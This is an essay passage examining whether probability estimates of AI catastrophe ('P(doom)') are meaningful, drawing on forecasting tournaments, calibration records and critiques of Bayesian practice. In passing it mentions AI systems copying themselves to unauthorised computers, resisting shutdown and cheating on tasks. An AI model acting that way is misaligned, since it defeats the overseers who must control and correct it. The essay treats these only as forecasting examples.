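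One question in the study is much closer to P(doom). In 1997 the participants estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat:

| By | Nuclear specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 5% | 13% |
| 2022 | 11% | 18% |
| 2047 | 29% | 30% |
| 2097 | 40% | 42% |

Nobody had used one by 2022, so the specialists scored better on the first two rows. But their lead depended on a single event. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, they would have scored worse than the others, with an average Brier score of 0.85 against 0.73 and a log score of 3.21 against 2.63. Tetlock and colleagues warn that any sudden disaster will ruin the records of the best forecasters if they had given it a lower probability than everyone else. They recommend the log score for catastrophes because it penalizes that mistake more heavily.

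Even if we trusted the specialists more, their record wouldn't help with the 2047 or 2097 forecast, because the two groups' forecasts for those years are nearly the same.

The study also used a check that doesn't require waiting. If a danger has a constant yearly probability f, the chance that it happens at least once in T years is

1 − (1 − f)^T

A constant 1% yearly risk of nuclear war compounds to about 63% over a century. People tend to raise their estimates too little as the period gets longer. The nuclear specialists' forecasts for 10 and 25 years matched this compounding most closely, and those specialists were also the most accurate.

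We can apply the same check to P(doom) today. Someone who gives 10% by 2036, and thinks the yearly risk will stay the same, should give about 54% by 2100. Someone who gives a much lower figure for 2100 may expect the danger to pass once people learn to control advanced AI, but they should be able to give that reason. Passing the check shows that a person's estimates are consistent with their assumptions, but the 10% could still be a bad guess.

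### The XPT forecasts that have resolved

The XPT's organisers asked the same people about the next few years and about 2100, including the risk of extinction, hoping that accuracy on the short-term questions would show whose long-term forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) gives the first results, for the 38 of the XPT's 172 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

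Both groups badly underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each gave to the results AI achieved on three tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
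| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results mostly reflect the same surprise, that language models improved faster than people expected. If we count them as one event and compare the groups' average probabilities, 24.6% and 9.7%, they favour the experts' forecasts by about 2.5 to 1. Treating them as four independent successes would raise that ratio to about 65 to 1 and make the experts look far more skilled than the evidence warrants.

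The superforecasters made smaller errors than the experts on green technology, where both groups were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000. Superforecasters expected too much change on these questions, so their errors on the AI questions don't show that they generally expect too little.

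*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute's full report, found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall, so the results on these questions don't support Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for superforecasters over AI experts. Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored worse than about 97% of participants in a typical distribution would. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts also improved accuracy considerably.

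But individual participants failed to beat two simple methods, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit both methods. The first method would also give human extinction a probability of zero, and its record on that question would be perfect as long as humans survived. A person's or formula's good score for predicting little change is therefore weak evidence about P(doom).

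The Forecasting Research Institute then compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The XPT's results therefore don't currently support either the superforecasters' low estimates of catastrophe or the experts' higher ones. Skill at short-term forecasting may still be useful for estimating P(doom), because 38 questions on such varied subjects are a fairly weak test.

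The underestimates of AI progress are relevant to only part of P(doom). They are a reason to doubt the superforecasters' 2022 view that advanced AI was probably far off, and so to give more weight to their forecasts of what would happen if it arrived sooner. But a model's gold medal in mathematics is little evidence of whether people could stop an AI system that was trying to take power.

### Grading forecasters on one another

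For its most distant questions, the XPT used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting one another's forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if every team expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural choice for all of them.

Suppose two teams are guessing the number of coffee beans in a jar, and each wins a prize for matching the other's answer. If they can weigh the jar, both should do so carefully, because each expects the other to do the same. If the jar is instead locked in a cupboard with "about 500" written on the door, both should answer 500. They may win the prize, but their agreement isn't evidence of how many beans are in the jar.

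Karger and colleagues found the method as accurate as ordinary scoring on checkable questions, which are like the unlocked jar. This is good evidence that the incentive works when careful thought brings people closer to the truth.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that result but doubt that it carries over to AI catastrophe. The method assumes that forecasters who work harder will get closer to the right answer, and that they have no easier way to predict one another. Narayanan and Kapoor think there is too little evidence about AI catastrophe for the first assumption to hold. They also point out that the XPT's medians are now public, so forecasters in a future tournament could start from those figures and adjust them slightly. The estimates might then converge without anyone having learned anything.

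Reciprocal scoring can also discourage people from reporting a discovery. Suppose one team finds a strong new argument that the risk is 4% rather than 0.4%, but doubts that the other teams have found it. To win the prize, the team should report a figure near 0.4%. The XPT reduced this problem by letting participants share their arguments, though that helps only if others read them and find them convincing.

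*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), co-written by Tetlock, one of the inventors of reciprocal scoring, accepts that forecasting tournaments fit existential risk badly, because feedback comes slowly and good short-term stand-ins for the outcome are hard to find. It proposes using reciprocal scoring alongside ordinary accuracy, not in place of it, and applying it to other judgments, such as which short-term questions would be most informative and which policies would reduce the risk most. Agreement on a good list of short-term questions might be more useful than agreement on a number for 2100, because forecasts on those questions could be checked against events sooner.

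### What an adequate record would contain

Suppose a forecaster wants her record to support a claim like Hubinger's, that AI has at least a 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years. She would first need many resolved forecasts with probabilities close to that one. If she had made 200 independent forecasts at 10%, about 20 of the events should happen, though chance variation would usually put the number anywhere between 12 and 28. Her record could then show that her "10%" doesn't mean 3% or 25%, but it couldn't distinguish 10% from 8%. To support a claim of 1%, she would need about 1,000 forecasts at that level, and between 4 and 16 of those events should happen.

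The questions would have to be about AI systems escaping control and people trying to regain it. She might forecast whether a particular company will report that a model copied itself to a computer it had no permission to use, or whether operators will need more than a day to shut down a system that is causing damage. The questions about recovery matter most, because the superforecasters disagreed most with Carlsmith about recovery. Forecasting only test scores would show whether she understands the speed of AI progress, which is a different skill. The questions would also need to cover different companies and countries so that one bad month at one laboratory didn't decide half of them.

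Her record would have to cover long periods as well. She could forecast each kind of event over one, three and ten years, and we could see how quickly her accuracy declined. Tetlock's results on borders and nuclear weapons suggest that it might fall quickly on some topics and slowly on others. But if she made her first ten-year forecasts today, we wouldn't have all the results until 2036, when Hubinger's own deadline passes. Anyone who needs to judge his estimate sooner will have to rely on shorter forecasts and assume something about how well accuracy on those predicts accuracy on longer ones.

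Finally, the record should include early events on which people with high and low estimates of P(doom) disagree. If both sides give an event a 30% chance, its outcome favours neither. If people with high estimates give it 40% and people with low estimates give it 10%, the event favours the first group by 4 to 1 if it happens and the second by 1.5 to 1 if it doesn't.

The XPT has at least one question like this, on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1. Either answer would also tell us more about when AGI arrives than about what happens next. Participants in the institute's 2023 follow-up looked for better questions for two months, but even the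 best ones they found would close only a small part of the gap between the two sides.

A forecaster who met all these conditions would still be extrapolating from failures that people survived to one they would not survive. But a sceptic would have a reason to give her 10% estimate more weight than a stranger's. No published record comes close to meeting these conditions. If a forecaster made 200 one-year forecasts at the end of 2026, she could publish the first results at the end of 2027, about nine years before the deadline on Hubinger's forecast.

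## Whether the objection reaches rationalist practice

P(doom) is the best-known number to come out of the rationalist community, but rationalists also put probabilities on elections, vaccines, their friends' relationships and their own weight. Someone who rejects P(doom) as made up therefore has to decide whether they object to this number or to the practice of producing such numbers. Masrani and Chugg object to the practice, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think quantified forecasts are generally good but object to using P(doom) to guide policy.

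### What rationalists say about inventing numbers

The community's own writers disagree about whether people should make up probabilities. Yudkowsky advised against it in *When (Not) to Use Probabilities* (2008). "Numbers should come from numbers," he wrote, meaning that people shouldn't use a non-numerical procedure, such as consulting a gut feeling, to produce what looks like a numerical probability. A baseball player does better to trust a practised eye than to calculate where the ball will land, and Yudkowsky thinks people often do better to rely on a vague feeling of uncertainty in the same way. If they turn that feeling into "one in a thousand", such events won't necessarily happen once in a thousand times, because the brain isn't that well calibrated.

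Yudkowsky's example was the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. A speaker at a conference on global catastrophes had put at least a 1 in 1,000 chance on an error in the papers that showed the machine was safe, and at least a 1 in 1,000 chance on the machine destroying the world if there was one. Multiplying these gives at least a one in a million chance of the machine destroying the world. The argument has the same form as the one Ord and colleagues published that year. Yudkowsky would have accepted it without the numbers. He objected that they made shaky reasoning look authoritative, and that they made it seem another physics paper might reduce the risk, when the speaker could have made the same argument about any paper. He would rather have debated a general rule of banning physics experiments whenever the safety argument might contain a mistake.

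This is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor wrote sixteen years later. Lists of P(doom) estimates put his own above 95%, and his rule, taken at face value, counts against that figure too. He also admitted that his position was inconsistent. A lottery with a one in a million chance of destroying the world would alarm him more than the collider did, yet he doubted he could make a million statements as safe as "the collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only once. He reasoned that adjusting one belief to fit the other wouldn't make either more accurate, so he left the inconsistency alone.

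Alexander (2013) defends using invented estimates in *If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics*. He describes a student at a rationality class who refused to estimate the chance of a computer breaking down in a given month, because any answer would be made up. Alexander replies that a listener can still learn from an invented 5% that breakdowns are uncommon. If the true figure is 20%, the guess is off by 15 percentage points, while a number picked at random between 0 and 100 would be off by 34 on average.

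He concedes that a random number is a feeble opponent, and that the real competitor is ordinary judgement. So he turns to a medical puzzle that ordinary judgement gets badly wrong. In the usual version, 1% of the women screened have breast cancer. The test comes back positive for 80% of those who have it and for 9.6% of those who don't. The chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer is then:

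(0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 7.8%

Most doctors say about 80%. Suppose a doctor has forgotten the 1% and has to guess it. If she guesses 3%, the formula gives 20%, and if she guesses 0.3%, it gives 2.4%. Either way, her made-up number brings her much closer to the truth than her intuition would.

I think this supports less than the essay's title promises.

In Alexander's example, the doctor invents one input and takes the other two from trials. His other examples also rely mainly on arithmetic. People will pay about the same to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000, and anyone who multiplies will notice the mistake. Hubinger's "more than 10%" is a judgement expressed as a percentage, which is what Yudkowsky warned against, and it isn't used in a calculation of this kind. Carlsmith's chain of premises is closer to the use Alexander recommends, although he had to supply all six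 inputs himself.

Alexander doesn't think the number should settle a decision either. He thinks people who rely on calculation can end up handing everything they own to a cult, and that gut feeling is good at preventing this. He wants calculation as a second opinion because it makes different mistakes from gut feeling, even though it lacks common sense.

Holden Karnofsky gives the fullest account of the method in *Bayesian Mindset*, which he names after the school of statistics that treats probabilities as degrees of belief. A person first turns an opinion into something they expect to observe, so that "this bill is bad for America" becomes "this bill will lead to a recession, a debt crisis or high inflation within two years". They then give that outcome a probability and decide how much they care about it.

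He estimates the probability using de Finetti's ticket, which in this case is worth $100 if fully self-driving cars are on sale by 2030. He wouldn't buy the ticket for $80 or sell it for $20, so his probability is somewhere between 20% and 80%, and he says 50% wouldn't be too crazy. He admits that this comes from "pretty much pure intuition". Research can improve the estimate later.

During the pandemic he used the method to decide whether to visit two friends indoors. He put the chance of catching Covid at 1 in 2,000. He then estimated the harm of an infection by adding up a 1 in 500 chance of losing 50 years of life, a 10% chance of something as bad as losing a year, and a 50% chance of something as bad as losing two weeks. That comes to about 80 days, and 1/2,000 of 80 days is roughly an hour. If his guesses were three times too low, the expected loss would be three hours, and he could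 still use that answer to decide.

Karnofsky is enthusiastic about the method, but he lists several drawbacks. It neglects knowledge that people can't easily turn into a prediction, such as a sense that an unusual office structure will go wrong somehow. It also leads to what he calls modesty probabilities, where someone gives 1% or 10% to an outcome that feels almost impossible, "just because who knows". This is a serious problem for P(doom), because a 10% based on years of work on alignment looks the same as a 10% given out of reluctance to sound overconfident. He also says the method has little evidence behind it and "a thin track record".

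### One writer's numbers about AI

*My AI Opinions*, which Alexander published on Astral Codex Ten in June 2026, shows how a practised rationalist produces such numbers. He gives reasons for nearly all of them, but they are very different kinds of reasons.

| Question | His figures | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| When could AI do 90% of knowledge-work jobs? | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 | A measured trend in the length of tasks AI can complete |
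| How long after that until it does half of them? | 25% under 3 years, 50% under 10 | Personal computers took about 20 years, and AI is spreading faster |
| How long until it clearly beats the top human geniuses in 90% of fields? | 25% under 1 year, 50% under 4, 75% under 10 | Programs soon went from beating professionals at chess and Go to beating everyone |
| How long until people couldn't stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them? | 25% under 3 years, 50% under 10, 75% under 50 | A rough combination of his other answers |
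| Would the first such AIs want to? | 50% if companies follow only normal incentives, 20% at the present level of effort | Arguments on both sides |
| If they don't eliminate humanity, does it permanently lose its potential some other way? | 30% | Arguments on both sides |

The first row has the best support. Its trend comes from METR, a research organisation that tests how long a task AI models can complete, and readers can dispute how far to extend the line on its graph. Alexander also says he mostly defers to a team of specialist forecasters and leaves some room for being "fundamentally wrong about everything". The second row is based on one earlier technology, with an adjustment, and the third on board games, which have fixed rules and a clear winner. Alexander himself calls the fourth "hand-wavey".

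By the fifth row there is nothing to measure. As reasons for pessimism, *My AI Opinions* points out that values like ours are a tiny fraction of the possible ones, and that many current AIs already cheat on their tasks. As reasons for optimism, it points out that language models seem surprisingly friendly, and that training them to behave well in some ways seems to make them behave well in many others. Alexander then argues that present safety work might lower the risk because an AI capable of solving the alignment problem may arrive before one that people can't stop. This explains why his second figure is below 50%, but not why it is 20% rather than 10% or 35%.

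The last two rows also combine to give a 44% chance of existential catastrophe once people can't stop AI, though Alexander doesn't state that number. The calculation is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3, and it assumes that such an AI succeeds whenever it wants to eliminate people. A journalist looking for Alexander's P(doom) could get 20% or 44% from the same essay, and either number would leave out the condition that AI reaches that point.

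### From one number to the whole practice

The argument for extending the criticism starts from the fact that rationalist practice allows people to state a probability when they have no data and no tested model. P(doom) is one such probability. If P(doom) is worthless, the practice allows worthless numbers, and we have no reason to trust the other numbers it produces.

The first two claims are largely true. Yudkowsky rejects the permission in his essay, but Alexander and Karnofsky both grant it, and most people who quote a P(doom) use it. The conclusion still doesn't follow, because a person's intuitive estimates can be reliable on questions where that person has often been corrected, as the nurse was, and unreliable where nobody has ever corrected them. Similarly, a cook who has checked a kitchen thermometer in ice and boiling water can still use it for soup, even if it gives an absurd reading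 in a pottery kiln.

A forecaster's good record on elections is no reason to trust their P(doom), because accuracy on one kind of question doesn't establish accuracy on a very different kind.

One part of the criticism, however, does apply to the whole practice and not only to P(doom). Masrani and Chugg complain that guesses and measurements look alike. Karnofsky describes the mindset as including the idea that *all* beliefs can be expressed as probabilities, so the practice has no limit beyond which people know to stop assigning them.

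### The numbers rationalists have scored

The main reply to the argument that the objection extends to rationalist practice is that rationalists are supposed to write their forecasts down, score them and adjust. In Econlib (2017), a blogger presented Alexander's scored predictions for 2014 to 2016 as an answer to the charge that rationalism is "just another kind of religion".

Alexander's results for 2020 are more informative than his good years. He had made 100 predictions that spring, about the pandemic, politics, technology and his own life. To score them, he turned each forecast below 50% into a forecast of the opposite, so that 10% for an event became 90% against it. Astral Codex Ten's *2020 Predictions* gives the results:

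| Stated confidence | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 7 | 22% |
| 60% | 8 | 8 | 50% |
| 70% | 15 | 6 | 71% |
| 80% | 14 | 8 | 64% |
| 90% | 16 | 3 | 84% |

He made too few predictions at 95% to judge. If he was well calibrated, about 59 of his 78 predictions from 60% to 90% should have been right, and 53 were. Most of the errors came from expecting lockdowns to end much sooner than they did and from failing to foresee a dispute with the New York Times that upset his plans for the blog. He wondered whether blaming these mistakes was partly an excuse. Someone who is calibrated over many years should look slightly underconfident in ordinary years and overconfident in strange ones, and he had been 4% underconfident in 2019. That may be right, but it isn't reassuring about P(doom), because a year in which AI threatened humanity would be very strange.

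He also chose the questions himself, and several were about his weight and his housemates. A reader of the Econlib post suspected that he was just learning to make fewer predictions. The LessWrong post *Evaluating 2021 ACX Predictions*, which reviews the following year's list, calls calibration important but "a small part of making good predictions".

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the grant-maker that employed Carlsmith, has a larger record. Its staff could attach forecasts to each grant they recommended, such as a 70% chance that a charity would have staff in two more European countries by a certain date. Prieto (2022) reports in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* that they had made 2,850 forecasts by March 2022 and had scored 743 of them as true or false. The scored forecasts were fairly well calibrated. Their average Brier score was 0.217, where 0 is perfect and forecasting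 50% every time would score 0.25. Untrained volunteers in their first year at the Good Judgment Project scored about 0.21.

So the staff had a roughly accurate sense of their own uncertainty, but they weren't very good at telling which grants would succeed. Prieto suggests that telling them apart takes research, and the staff produced most forecasts in seconds or minutes. Events they called more than 90% likely happened only slightly more than half the time, though there were just eight of those. Events they gave a chance of 10% or less, and 6% on average, happened 12% of the time. The number of cases is small, but the result is a reason not to assume that people who quote low probabilities for bad outcomes must be exaggerating.

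These results have weaknesses too. Forecasters usually scored their own forecasts, and 487 forecasts were overdue for scoring. The charity evaluator GiveWell has also collected its forecasts and had results for 198 of the 660 it made from 2021 to 2023. It called its score reasonable but thought the exercise needed a lot of work to become really useful.

Metaculus forecasters don't score their own forecasts. According to *Exploring Metaculus Community Predictions*, the site's combined forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.126 in March 2023, counting forecasts from the whole time each question was open. That is much better than Open Philanthropy's score, though the questions were different. On AI questions, however, the average was 0.237, barely better than answering 50% to every question. In a separate tally of forecasts made a year before the answer was known, the community scored 0.145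 on 334 questions of all kinds and 0.254 on just 13 AI questions.

Thirteen questions can't settle much, but the direction of the result matters. The practice's best-known failure and one of its weaker records are in the same subject. Open Philanthropy had paid for more evidence in 2019, when it commissioned forecasts of AI progress over periods from six months to more than six years. People who were only displaying confidence would have little reason to pay for a test of it. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that 69 of the 111 questions had answers by June 2023.

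### The same test on five forecasts

Some of these numbers have support and others don't, so it is more useful to test each one separately than to accept or reject them all. We can ask whether similar past cases exist, whether anyone has a tested model, whether the forecaster finds out the answer soon enough to learn from it, and whether anyone has a scored record on similar questions.

| Forecast | Similar cases | Tested model | Feedback | Scored record |
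|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain tomorrow | Thousands | Yes | Next day | Yes, very long |
| Who wins an election | Dozens | Partly | Within months | Yes |
| Whether a published study will replicate | Hundreds | Partly | Months or years, if somebody repeats it | Yes, but short |
| People land on Mars by 2050 | A few, loosely similar | For the flight, but not for the funding | By 2050, with some milestones sooner | Only on nearby questions |
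| AI causes an existential catastrophe | Disputed | No | Too late or never | No |

Rain forecasts pass all the tests. Election forecasts do nearly as well, even though each election is unique, because pollsters measure something closely connected to the result and other elections show how far polls tend to miss. Election models are less well supported than the weather service's because there have been far fewer elections than rainy days.

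The probability that a study will replicate can sound invented and still have support. A psychologist who reads a surprising paper and says "30% that this holds up" is reporting an impression, but there are results to compare it with. Researchers have repeated hundreds of published experiments, and in the best-known project, which repeated 100 psychology studies, fewer than half of the original findings held up. Researchers have also let people bet on the outcomes in advance, and the bets predicted them better than chance. Anyone can test their own estimates by listing forecasts for the next batch of replications and comparing them with the results.

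There is less evidence to support a probability for a human landing on Mars. Alexander uses 5% as an example of what an expert might give for 2050. Engineers understand the flight well, and robots have made the trip. It is much harder to predict whether a government or a company will pay to send people, and keep paying, and the Moon landings are almost the only precedent. Forecasters can practise on nearer questions. In 2020 Alexander gave an 80% chance that SpaceX's Crew Dragon capsule would reach orbit that year and a 40% chance that the company's much larger Starship would. Only Crew Dragon did. A few hundred forecasts like these would show whether somebody understands the space industry, but they would be weaker evidence that the person can predict what governments will want in the 2040s.

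The estimate for an AI catastrophe fails or nearly fails in every column, for reasons shown by the forecasting evidence. But the Mars estimate is closer to the AI estimate than to the rain forecast, so a critic who dismisses P(doom) for lacking support should also be uneasy about the 5% for Mars. The critic can reasonably treat the two differently in practice, because nobody proposes to restrict an industry based on the Mars figure.

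Like P(doom), many of the other numbers rationalists care about are estimates of a kind nobody has scored. These include the chance of an existential catastrophe from all causes, the chance that humanity ever settles other star systems, and the number of people who will live if it does. Karnofsky has mixed feelings about an influential argument that doing as much good as possible comes down to reducing existential risk, because a "staggering number" of people could live later if we survive. Nobody has scored estimates of anything like that number, or of the chance of affecting whether those people exist. The same is true of the table's 30% for humanity losing its potential in some other way, since people might argue for centuries about whether that had happened.

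Old forecasts don't help much with these. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for the track record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found it hard to learn anything useful. Many forecasts were too vague to judge, and even for precise ones the facts could be difficult to find.

The objection applies only partly to Alexander's dates for AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, because they rest on a measured trend and the earliest can be checked at the end of 2027. A person can therefore reject his 20% estimate of P(doom) and still take some interest in his 2034 date for such AI.

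### Chapman on "pop Bayesianism"

Other critics see a deeper problem than a few unsupported numbers. David Chapman, who writes the online book Meaningness, calls the popular version of the rationalist approach "pop Bayesianism", after Bayes' rule, the formula used in the breast cancer example to update a probability given new evidence. Chapman accepts the formula but complains that its admirers hardly ever use it. He says they actually teach people to be less sure of their beliefs, especially when the evidence goes against those beliefs, which he regards as common sense. He thinks they honour the formula as a religious symbol, to show respect for rationality and membership of the group. He worries that this makes them overconfident, because they think mathematics supports their views.

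Alexander replied in 2013, in Slate Star Codex's *On first looking into Chapman's "Pop Bayesianism"*. He thinks the Bayesian approach only looks obvious to people who already have it. Some people treat every claim as proved or unproved, and others decide that since nothing is certain, nothing is worth believing. A Bayesian holds beliefs with some confidence and adjusts it as evidence comes in. Alexander remembers a discussion at a psychiatric hospital about whether to detain a man who had made vaguely suicidal remarks. Another student said they had to if there was any chance the man would shoot himself. Alexander answered that there was some chance *anyone* would, and asked where to draw the line. The student laughed at him, but the senior psychiatrist sided with Alexander.

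Alexander accepts that people don't need probability theory in everyday life, just as they don't need grammar to speak their own language. He thinks they need it for less familiar questions, such as those about politics, religion or charity. This is a good answer to the charge that the method is useless, but it creates a difficulty for P(doom). People get the feedback that makes their numbers trustworthy on familiar questions, so the method has been checked least on the unfamiliar ones, where they need it most.

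Chapman answered in the comments that everyone already handles degrees of belief. For example, a colleague who is asked whether Bob will be at the lunch meeting might say he thinks so, but suggest calling to check if he learns that you need to hand Bob something important. Chapman agreed that Bayesian methods are right for the problems they address, but said that these are a small part of working out what is true. Another commenter made a similar point about a man who liked to tell friends he was 80% likely to come to a games night, saying that "I'm a little tired, but I might" would have told them more.

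Chapman lists several sources of uncertainty that a single number lumps together. A forecaster may be unsure because the system is chaotic, because nobody can observe the important facts, because conditions are changing, because the measurements are poor, because the model is wrong, or because the forecaster can't think it all through. Statisticians can reply that they have methods for each of these, and weather forecasters deal with chaos every day. But using those methods requires knowing which kind of uncertainty is present, and a bare percentage doesn't record that.

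Most of the uncertainty about tomorrow's rain comes from chaos and imperfect measurements, so more weather stations would help. A large part of the uncertainty about AI catastrophe comes from not knowing whether anyone has described the problem correctly, and more measurements of today's models might reduce that only a little. An estimate of 30% should therefore lead to different next steps in the two cases.

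The scored records give only limited support to Chapman's fear of overconfidence. Alexander was slightly underconfident in 2019 and overconfident in 2020, and Open Philanthropy's staff were mostly about right. These records can't show whether the same people are overconfident about questions nobody scores, where Chapman's worry would matter most.

### Hypotheses that nobody has listed

A more technical objection comes from within LessWrong. Bayes' rule describes how to shift belief among a set of hypotheses. It assumes that people know every hypothesis in the set and how the hypotheses are logically connected, but real people know neither.

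Suppose someone gives a 98% chance that the United States will exist in 2100 and a 98% chance that California will be a US state then, treating the two questions as unrelated. Then they notice that California can't be a US state if there is no United States. Ruling out that combination and rescaling the rest leaves California at about 98% but raises the United States to 99.96%. Their probability that the country won't exist has fallen by a factor of about 50, even though they have learned nothing new about the future.

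The problem gets worse with longer chains. If a person starts with 70% for each of ten statements, and each statement implies the next, the same procedure raises the last one to 99.99%. A defender can rightly say that the starting numbers were careless because they ignored connections the person already knew about. But people know far more connections than they can write down, so they will always ignore some. The AI researchers who gave human loss of control a higher probability than the broader danger that includes it had ignored one such connection.

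New ideas are also difficult to handle with Bayes' rule. In 1900 nobody could have included nuclear war in a list of ways for civilisation to end. A careful person might have reserved 5% for "something I haven't thought of", but they couldn't have used Bayes' rule to divide that 5% when physicists discovered fission. To update on a piece of evidence, they would have needed to know how likely that evidence was if the unknown idea was true.

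Most rationalists reply that they don't apply the rule literally to everything. They use it as a standard for detecting that their beliefs contain an error, even if it doesn't show where the error is. This seems a fair defence of the practice, but it gives up the claim that the mathematics supports any particular P(doom). Alexander's 20%, for example, comes almost entirely from intuition. The LessWrong post *Against Bayesianism* argues that the suggestive names of the theory's concepts hide how much applying them to real life depends on intuition.

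The objection affects the five forecasts unequally. An election result also has countless possible causes, from a scandal to a storm on polling day, but a forecaster doesn't have to list them, because polls and past results already reflect their combined effect. AI catastrophe has no comparable data, so the forecaster has to imagine the routes to disaster and the ways people might prevent it, and the estimate leaves out whatever they fail to imagine.

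### Numbers as a sign of membership

Chapman's remark about religion also applies to how people use P(doom) in conversation. Asking for someone's number can be a greeting, and having one ready shows that a person knows the community and takes its central worry seriously. The figure may also signal commitment if it is high or independence if it is low, and people can send all these signals without lying.

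Karnofsky thinks many political statements are "fake beliefs", which people express to show solidarity with a group. He recommends translating them into predictions to find out whether they mean anything. This method was supposed to prevent empty statements, but P(doom) already has the form of a prediction, so it passes the test even when the speaker means nothing by it.

The estimate in the forum post *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* may well be both sincere and a signal of group membership. Its writer had published a figure of 3.38% just over a year earlier, shortly after debating Shapira at a forecasting festival. It is hard to take the decimal places seriously when the estimate grew fivefold in about a year. But the writer followed rationalist practice by publishing the old number beside the new one and giving reasons for the change. To judge how much of the 17.42% is belief, a reader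 could ask which events during that year would have lowered it.

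## Ranges, thresholds and decisions without a trusted number

A legislator who trusts neither 17.42% nor Hubinger's "more than 10%" still has to vote on AI laws. People who defend quoting P(doom) often say she can't avoid probabilities by refusing to state one. They argue that if she votes against a safety measure, she is acting as though the risk were too low to justify it, so she might as well say how high she thinks it is.

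They are right that her vote implies something, but it implies much less than a number. Take a measure that costs 1 unit and removes a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe whose loss is 1,000 units. If p is the probability of the catastrophe without the measure, the expected benefit is p × 0.1 × 1,000, or 100p, which exceeds the cost when p is above 1%. In general, a measure that costs c and removes a fraction r of a risk whose loss is L pays if

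p > c / (r × L)

Someone who votes for the measure on these grounds reveals only that she puts p above 1%. She might think it is 2% or 90%.

The XPT's two best-known medians, 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts, show when the exact figure matters. The losses in this table are illustrative and far smaller than the loss from human extinction.

| Loss | Threshold | At 0.38% | At 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
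| 100 | 10% | Reject | Reject |
| 1,000 | 1% | Reject | Adopt |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | Adopt | Adopt |

The medians differ by a factor of eight, but they lead to different votes only in the middle row. The legislator can ignore the dispute in the other two.

A vote against the measure is harder to interpret. She might accept the 3% but expect the measure to remove only a hundredth of the risk, which would raise the middle threshold to 10%. If she agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger, no value of p would change her vote. We can infer a probability from her vote only if we already know what she thinks about the cost, the effect and the loss.

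### Starting from the decision

Aryeh Englander, who has studied ways of estimating P(doom) for his PhD, proposes finding the thresholds before estimating anything. We would first ask at which probabilities our decision would change, then use models and expert judgement to get a rough range. If the whole range lies between two neighbouring thresholds, we can stop. For example, someone who would do the same thing for any P(doom) between 10% and 90% doesn't need to settle whether it is 30% or 60%. If the range crosses a threshold, we ask whether more research would be worth the effort, and if so, we split the question into parts and repeat the process.

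Suppose the legislator in the middle row of the table thinks 0.38% and 3% are equally likely to be right. If she adopts the measure now, her expected net gain is 0.69 units, the average of a loss of 0.62 and a gain of 2. If research first showed her which figure was right, she would adopt the measure only at 3%, and her expected gain would be 1 unit. The research is therefore worth up to 0.31 units, nearly a third of the cost of the measure. In the other two rows it is worth nothing, because she would vote the same way whatever the result.

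Englander admits that choosing the thresholds is difficult. A question on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How should we think about the decision relevance of models estimating p(doom)?*, asks whether decision-makers need to know only whether the risk is above or below one threshold, or its order of magnitude. Its writer couldn't think of concrete examples of such decisions. This gap is awkward for people who consider P(doom) important for policy, since they could easily fill it by naming a law they would support at 3% but not at 0.3%.

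### Credences that cover a range

The legislator could also answer with a range. An imprecise credence is a belief represented by a range or set of probabilities instead of one number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each have a precise opinion. When new evidence arrives, every member updates by the usual rule.

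In 2005 the philosopher James Joyce made an influential case for imprecise credences, which are ranges of probabilities rather than single numbers. He distinguishes the balance of evidence (how far it favours one answer) from its weight (how much of it there is). If a coin has landed heads on about half of a hundred tosses, Joyce would represent our belief that it will land heads next time as 50%. If we know nothing about the coin, the evidence is just as balanced but has no weight, so he would use the whole range from 0% to 100%. He thinks people need ranges because the evidence is unspecific, and that a cleverer person with the same evidence would need one too.

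People often choose as if they had such ranges. If an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions, many people would rather bet on red than on blue, which suggests they think red is more likely. But they would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they think blue is more likely than red. No single set of probabilities fits both choices. Someone who gives blue a range from 0 to 2/3, and dislikes bets with unknown odds, can make both. People may also suspect that whoever is offering the bets has rigged the urn.

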